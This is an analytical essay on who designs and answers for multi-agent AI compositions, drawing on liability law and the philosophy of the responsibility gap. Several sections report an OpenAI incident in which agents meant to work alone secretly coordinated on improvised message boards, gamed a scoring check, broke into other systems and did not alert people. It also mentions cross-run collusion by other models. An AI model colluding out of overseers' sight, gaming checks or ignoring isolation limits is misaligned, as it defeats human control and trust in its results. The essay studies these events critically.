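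Many agents specialized in one part of a project, which they called a lane. They also developed rules for shared resources that let an agent own something, tell others to hold off or veto a plan. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then uploaded a backup, and the owner later thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead.

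The agents seem to have been organized more loosely than the "sprawling hierarchy" described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The main coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and other agents sent the rest. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that came from this coordinator directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

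The evidence on how well the agents cooperated has another weakness. Wijk and colleagues had only six days on site and far too many records to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. These agents often directed large trees of subagents of their own. The researchers warn that their agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the group being studied coordinated.

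### Did the group have a goal of its own?

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent could not have reached, even by running for a very long time. Some of the group's experiments showed what happened after an agent submitted its answer. That agent had stopped running by then, so only the other agents could use the results.

But the group was not especially effective. The agents spent much of their effort getting around a scoring check that they expected but OpenAI wasn't running. They had worked out within hours how to produce the answers and could have passed by submitting them.

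It is harder to say whether the group had its own goal. Agents joined and left, but the search for a trick that would work on every task continued. Activity fell sharply early on July 12, when many agents stopped, including all the main coordinators of the intrusion. By the next day, another agent was coordinating some of the remaining work. No agent had been instructed to look for such a trick, and the agents' instructions ruled out shortcuts of this kind.

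However, nearly every member needed a passing score, so it had its own reason to search. Wijk and colleagues had records analyzed from 100 agents that joined the intrusion in its busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 showed an interest in how the scoring worked, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labor and 21 mentioned helping others. By Dennett's standard, an observer could predict most of what happened from the agents' individual goals.

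The best evidence for a group goal is that some agents volunteered to help the others by running experiments that could ruin their own task, though sometimes under pressure from recruiters. One agreed to end its run even though it had a very large budget left. But many volunteers believed they had little to lose because they had already spoiled their own chance of passing. Another agent canceled its experiment minutes before submitting its answer because the risk to its own task seemed too high.

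The group also affected what its members were willing to do. Many recognized that the intrusion was outside their task, but one continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". A search of all the records found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them tried. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group can therefore be less safe than its members. But Anderson adds that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the others' example may only have encouraged them to do what they were inclined to do anyway.

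### Did delegation training cause it?

OpenAI trains its leading models to delegate to subagents through a permitted collaboration tool. The company says it wants agents to stay isolated in most training and testing, and that it turns on the delegation features in only a fraction of cases. After the incident, it searched its training records and found rare cases in which agents had improvised ways to communicate even though the tool was off. Training then reinforced this behavior.

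OpenAI believes the habit generalized from training with the tool. A model that earns higher scores by cooperating with subagents may learn that other agents are useful in general, and look for them even when it is supposed to work alone. In one training run, the more serious kind of improvised communication, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply, although improvised communication did not become more common overall.

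This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI inferred it from records after the fact. The same training rewarded some agents for getting answers in unintended ways, so they may have learned to use anything that worked, including each other. OpenAI could separate these causes by training a similar model without the delegation tasks and checking whether it still looked for other agents. Anderson would be less worried if delegation training were the main cause than if models had learned to form groups as a general strategy for earning rewards.

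The outside investigators neither confirm nor reject OpenAI's account. One OpenAI researcher told them that training in collaboration might explain why agents treated messages from strangers as instructions. But their investigation did not cover the origins of the behavior, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

### How rare were the conditions?

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which a very persistent model was given impossible tasks and a long time to work on them, and received messages from other agents. The company had also turned off safeguards that it uses in its products, to measure what the models could do without them. In later experiments, using the harness and system prompt from its products made agents over 100 times less likely to break into other systems during the test.

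That is a large reduction in intrusions, but it doesn't show how often agents would still form a group. A group that only traded answers might not count as a failure in such an experiment.

Some evidence indicates that groups form more easily than OpenAI's description suggests. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. Collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes what was probably a separate group, whose members identified themselves as OpenAI agents. They made about 18,000 posts on a small volunteer website, where they shared answers to web research tasks. Anderson reports that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across separate test runs at the UK AI Security Institute. The intrusion may have needed an unusual combination of conditions, but agents have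 found each other in several different circumstances.

### Accident and design

People helped create the conditions for all of these groups. In the three-language experiment, the conflict arose because the agents' instructions could not all be carried out. A real company could give agents such instructions by accident if nobody compared them, and a rule about who may change the program would prevent most of the conflict. In the experiments with sellers and the shared processor, the researchers' rules made cooperation profitable. The agents sharing the processor formed an alliance without being prompted to, but an $80 fee was enough to weaken it.

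People at OpenAI deliberately trained models to cooperate, launched thousands of copies at once, and accidentally gave many of them impossible tasks. Nobody chose the group that formed, its coordinators or its rules. The incident doesn't fit even the weak reading of premise 4, in which people set the aims and limits, because the agents ignored the most important limit, that each should work alone. It does fit Drexler's warning about unintended agent-like behavior.

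The same kind of group can form by design or by accident, so its structure doesn't show whether anyone planned it. Hugging Face hosts spaces where people can add their agents to a shared project, and the agents coordinate on a message board. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was "not so surprised" that OpenAI's agents had worked together.

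No agent designed the whole group at OpenAI, either. The coordinators assigned work to agents that were already there, and at least two agents independently invented personal mailboxes. The agent that started the main message board apparently didn't realize it had done so. When replies arrived, it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

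## Who designs a composition that the model chooses?

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI gave a public account of what its agents had done together without any person directing them. The company answered for an arrangement it had not chosen. Designing a composition includes both choosing the arrangement and answering for it, among other things, so different parties can each have designed part of it.

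### Four senses of design

An architect pictures a building before it exists, chooses one plan over others, can read and revise the drawings, and has to explain to the client why the roof leaks. Designing a composition can involve the same four things:

- Foreseeing the arrangement means knowing before the run which subagents there will be and what they will do.
- Choosing it means settling on it when other arrangements were possible.
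- Being able to inspect and change it means having access to the roles and instructions, and the power to revise them.
- Answering for it means owing an explanation, and sometimes compensation, to people the result affects.

Perhaps nobody foresaw that the lead agent would add a subagent for import duties to the supplier comparison. The lead agent chose the addition, an employee who is watching can stop it, and the box company answers to its customers if it gets the duties wrong and has to raise prices.

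Some of these are matters of degree. If the lead agent adds this subagent in six out of ten runs of the same request, a developer who has tested the request can expect the subagent but can't be sure it will appear in any given run. Whether someone can change an arrangement also depends on when they see it. According to Moonshot AI, users of Agent Swarm can watch the list of subagents grow and follow each one's progress, but a user who reads the list after the swarm has finished can change only the next request.

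### The laboratory, the developer and the user

Moonshot, the laboratory that trained the model, has a good claim to be the designer. If it had chosen different rewards or training tasks, the same request might have produced a different swarm, or none. However, Moonshot's staff chose how the model tends to behave without knowing about the box company or its task. They could still expect a request that covers many independent sources to produce many subagents, even if they couldn't say which ones.

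The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on defective products, will soon hold manufacturers to something similar. It covers software and applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. According to its preamble, a manufacturer who gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable if that behavior causes harm. A laboratory could therefore be liable for an arrangement it did not foresee. But the directive protects only private individuals, so the box company couldn't use it to recover the cost of a bad flight. Manufacturers can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defense.

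The developer who sets the permissions knows more about how people will use the product and can change the limits the same day. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) centers responsibility for the whole service on the software around the model, which it calls the "agent" and this report calls the harness. It does so because nothing the model recommends takes effect until this software accepts it and activates the tools. In the paper's view, the software represents the intentions of its author or designer.

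Harnesses generally accept any correctly written spawning call within the limits, whether or not the role makes sense, so accepting a call doesn't mean the developer chose the arrangement. However, the developer could have added a check that rejects unsuitable roles or sends them to a person, so accepting every such call is also a decision. That is a good reason to hold developers responsible for the arrangement, even though they didn't choose it.

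The user supplies the goal, without which no subagent would start, and usually benefits. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* deals with cases where nobody seems responsible for a bad outcome. It recommends assigning responsibility mainly to people who had what it calls prerequisite control and expected to benefit personally. The box company hoped to save money, and it plausibly had prerequisite control too, since it could have decided not to use an agent.

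However, a user may not know that subagents exist. A careful user can ask for a plan first and restrict the roles, but then the user is doing some of the choosing. This defense of the user's claim to have designed the composition doesn't extend to someone who types a request and leaves the rest to the model.

### The model, or nobody

Moonshot AI says that Agent Swarm is "designed by AI itself". Differences between runs support this when everything that people set stays the same. If the same model, with the same permissions and request, adds a subagent for import duties in six runs out of ten, no human choice explains why it appears in some runs and not others. Chance explains part of the difference, because models usually pick their words with some randomness, but the lead agent also responds to what its subagents report.

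The company goes further and compares the swarm to a boss with employees. It also writes that freezing the subagents during training makes "all credit and responsibility" belong to the lead agent's decisions. Responsibility here means only that training should adjust those decisions, not that the lead agent owes anybody an explanation.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) objects that talk of machine agency makes people see machines, rather than human institutions, as responsible. It argues that recent incidents with agents show a growing delay between when people delegate work and when they check it, and that people remain responsible throughout.

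One can accept this and still hold that the model chose the arrangement, because choosing it is separate from being responsible for it. California law already separates the two. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), people who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves in court by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, so a court doesn't have to decide how autonomous the system was. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so the law leaves open whether the laboratory, the developer or the user should pay. The objection still has some force outside the courts, since people who read that an AI system designed itself may well conclude that no company is responsible for it.

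The remaining possibility is that nobody designed the composition, and it arose from separate choices that weren't meant to produce it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how, when agents trigger each other's behavior, responsibility can spread across owners, users and system designers in ways that "resist clean attribution". People tend to hold an agent's owner responsible, but agents don't reliably behave as if they were accountable to that owner.

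The answer "no one" is convenient for everyone who contributed. But in the ordinary case the lead agent chose the composition, and a log records the call in which it wrote the subagent's role. The answer is more plausible when a chain of agents spans several companies, because no party chose the whole chain.

### Do learning machines leave a responsibility gap?

Long before language models could delegate, philosophers were discussing machines whose actions nobody can be held responsible for. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. For ordinary machines, this means that the operator is responsible for what the machine does as long as it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The manufacturer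 transfers control to the operator through the manual, which explains what the machine will do.

Matthias argues that this rule fails for machines that learn. In one example, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which proves expensive. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but could not have predicted this wait. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for it, and that often nobody else has enough control to be responsible either, which leaves a responsibility gap. The manufacturer may still have to answer for selling such elevators without a proper warning.

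Matthias describes programmers who gradually lose control and become creators of "software organisms". In genetic programming, where simulated evolution produces the software, a layer of machine-written code comes between the programmers and their product. A lead agent that writes roles for subagents adds a similar layer, but in ordinary language. Matthias worries that nobody can read what a neural network has stored. This is also true of a lead agent's network, but anyone with access to an unencrypted log can read the instructions it gave a subagent, such as to look up import duties. People can therefore inspect the arrangement even when they can't predict what it will do.

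Matthias also argues that statistics don't solve the problem, because even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, a particular elevator may still make mistakes. Requiring a guarantee for each elevator seems too strict. Drug companies answer for side effects that they can predict only as rates. Likewise, a developer who knows that a lead agent leaves out the delivery deadline in one run in fifty can reasonably be expected to add a check.

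Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that the real difficulty is that too many people are responsible. On Kiener's account, a person is answerable for a harm if they helped cause it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. For example, a truck driver who runs over a child through bad luck still owes the parents an explanation, and it would be disrespectful to tell them that the accident had nothing to do with the driver.

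Kiener applies this to a self-driving car that crashes in fog. An engineer's software speeds the car up because it mistakes a brief gap in the fog for clear weather. The owner has fitted fuel-efficient tires that grip less well on wet roads. Neither the software nor the tires would have caused the crash alone, and the engineer and the owner are both answerable for it. Adding more contributors doesn't release anyone from answering, though a smaller contribution may make the obligation less pressing.

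If a subagent uses an outdated import duty and the box company orders from the wrong supplier, the laboratory, the developer and the employee who placed the order may all owe an explanation. It is less clear whether each was obliged to guard against this mistake. A laboratory should try to prevent its models from inventing figures, but it is harder to argue that the laboratory should have checked a customs table for the box company.

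Kiener's account closes much of the gap by separating responsibility from control. The truck driver did not foresee, choose or design the accident. So even if people always answer for what a lead agent assembles, this does not show that they designed it in any of the other senses.

People can also take on responsibility in advance. One proposal is that military commanders should accept blame and punishment for whatever the autonomous weapons under their command do. A common objection is that blame makes no sense without fault, even if the person agreed to it beforehand. It is easier to accept an obligation to explain what happened and try to put it right. Tomašev and colleagues treat delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. Before the box company turns on spawning, it could require a named employee to accept that obligation for every run,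 though this would not make the employee any better at predicting which subagents will appear.

### Five cases

The table applies the four senses to five kinds of composition.

| Case | Who foresees it | Who chooses it | Who can inspect and change it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predefined roles: the box company writes a price researcher and a contract reader | The company, except for how often each runs | The company chooses the roles, and the model chooses the assignments | The company | Mainly the company |
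| Trained swarm: Kimi's lead agent invents a role for import duties | Moonshot expects a swarm, but nobody expects this role | The lead agent | The user can watch, and Moonshot can retrain the model | Moonshot for the model, the user for relying on the result |
| Model-written role definition: Claude writes the file for a price checker | The user, in outline | Claude, based on the user's description | Anyone who can edit the file | Mainly the user who keeps the file |
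| Chain across companies: several firms' agents arrange the trip to Poland | Nobody foresees the whole | Each company or its agent chooses a link | Each company, for its own part | Each company, to those it has contracts with |
| Unpermitted group: agents that OpenAI meant to isolate find each other | Nobody | The agents, piece by piece | OpenAI, once it notices | OpenAI |

In every case, someone is responsible for at least part of the arrangement, but people foresee most of it only when the roles are predefined. The user can read and correct everything Claude wrote in the role file, so people can keep a lot of control without making the choice themselves.

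Responsibility for the whole chain is hardest to assign when it spans several companies. The EU directive offers a partial solution if defective products harm a private individual. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them, and that company can seek a contribution from the others. The injured person doesn't have to find out who chose which link, but still has to identify at least one liable company.

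### A manager who doesn't choose the staff

Suppose the director of the box company lets the head of purchasing hire up to five people within a budget. The purchasing team didn't arise by itself, even though the director interviewed no one. The director decided that there should be a team, limited its size and can replace the head of purchasing if the team performs badly. A user who lets Claude start up to five subagents seems to be in the same position.

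However, the head of purchasing can share the responsibility. If a new buyer takes bribes, the director can ask why nobody checked the buyer's references, and a court may hold the head of purchasing liable too. Claude can explain its choices, but it can't pay damages or lose its job, so people bear all the responsibility it might otherwise have shared.

The head of purchasing also chooses among applicants who already have their own skills and opinions, and who may object to a foolish instruction. A lead agent can write the role and then start a copy of a model to fill it. This gives the lead agent more influence over its team than a hiring manager usually has, but the team probably offers less independent judgment.

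Hiring five people also takes weeks or months, which gives the director plenty of time to step in, whereas five subagents may start and finish within minutes. The box company could make the lead agent wait for somebody to approve its plan, but then the director would be approving each hire, and the comparison with a manager who leaves the choice to somebody else would no longer hold.

### Three readings of the deliberate-assembly view

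The strong and weak readings of premise 4 concern how much of a composition people choose. There is also a weaker reading that concerns only the decision to build systems that can delegate. The deliberate-assembly view can therefore mean any of these:

| Reading | What people chose in the supplier comparison | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| People choose each composition | The import duties subagent and its role | A composition with a role that no person chose |
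| People choose the bounds | The aim, the tools and the limits | Compositions that regularly form outside the bounds, or for which nobody set bounds as a whole |
| People choose to build systems that compose | That there should be models able to start subagents | A system that learns to assemble others although nobody intended it to |

AOrchestra's run on the question about zodiac figures refutes the claim that people choose every composition. People might still usually choose it. To test this weaker claim, someone would have to count how many of the compositions in use are fixed pipelines or consist of predefined roles, and decide how to classify runs in which a person wrote the roles but the model chose which ones to use.

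The claim that people choose the bounds would be seriously weakened if agents kept forming groups despite competent efforts to isolate them, or if most delegation ran through chains of companies that each limited only their own part. A single failure is weaker evidence, because bounds that people designed can still fail. Defenders of the claim also need to decide whether default settings that a user never looked at count as bounds people chose.

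The claim that people choose to build systems that compose is the hardest to refute. Moonshot and OpenAI deliberately trained models to delegate. A clear counterexample would be a model that looked for other agents, or started copies of itself through an ordinary command line, when its developers had not trained it to delegate or given it a tool for doing so. If OpenAI is right that its agents' unauthorized communication resulted from their delegation training, the claim only barely holds, because people chose the training but not this result. The claim would fail if similar models did the same without that training, or if automated AI research produced and released such systems without any person deciding to build them.

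This last claim is safer because it is weaker. A decision to build models that can delegate shows that somebody wanted agents of this general kind, even if nobody wanted the particular one that ordered the wrong boxes. It doesn't give people the finished product that Drexler wanted them to test before use.
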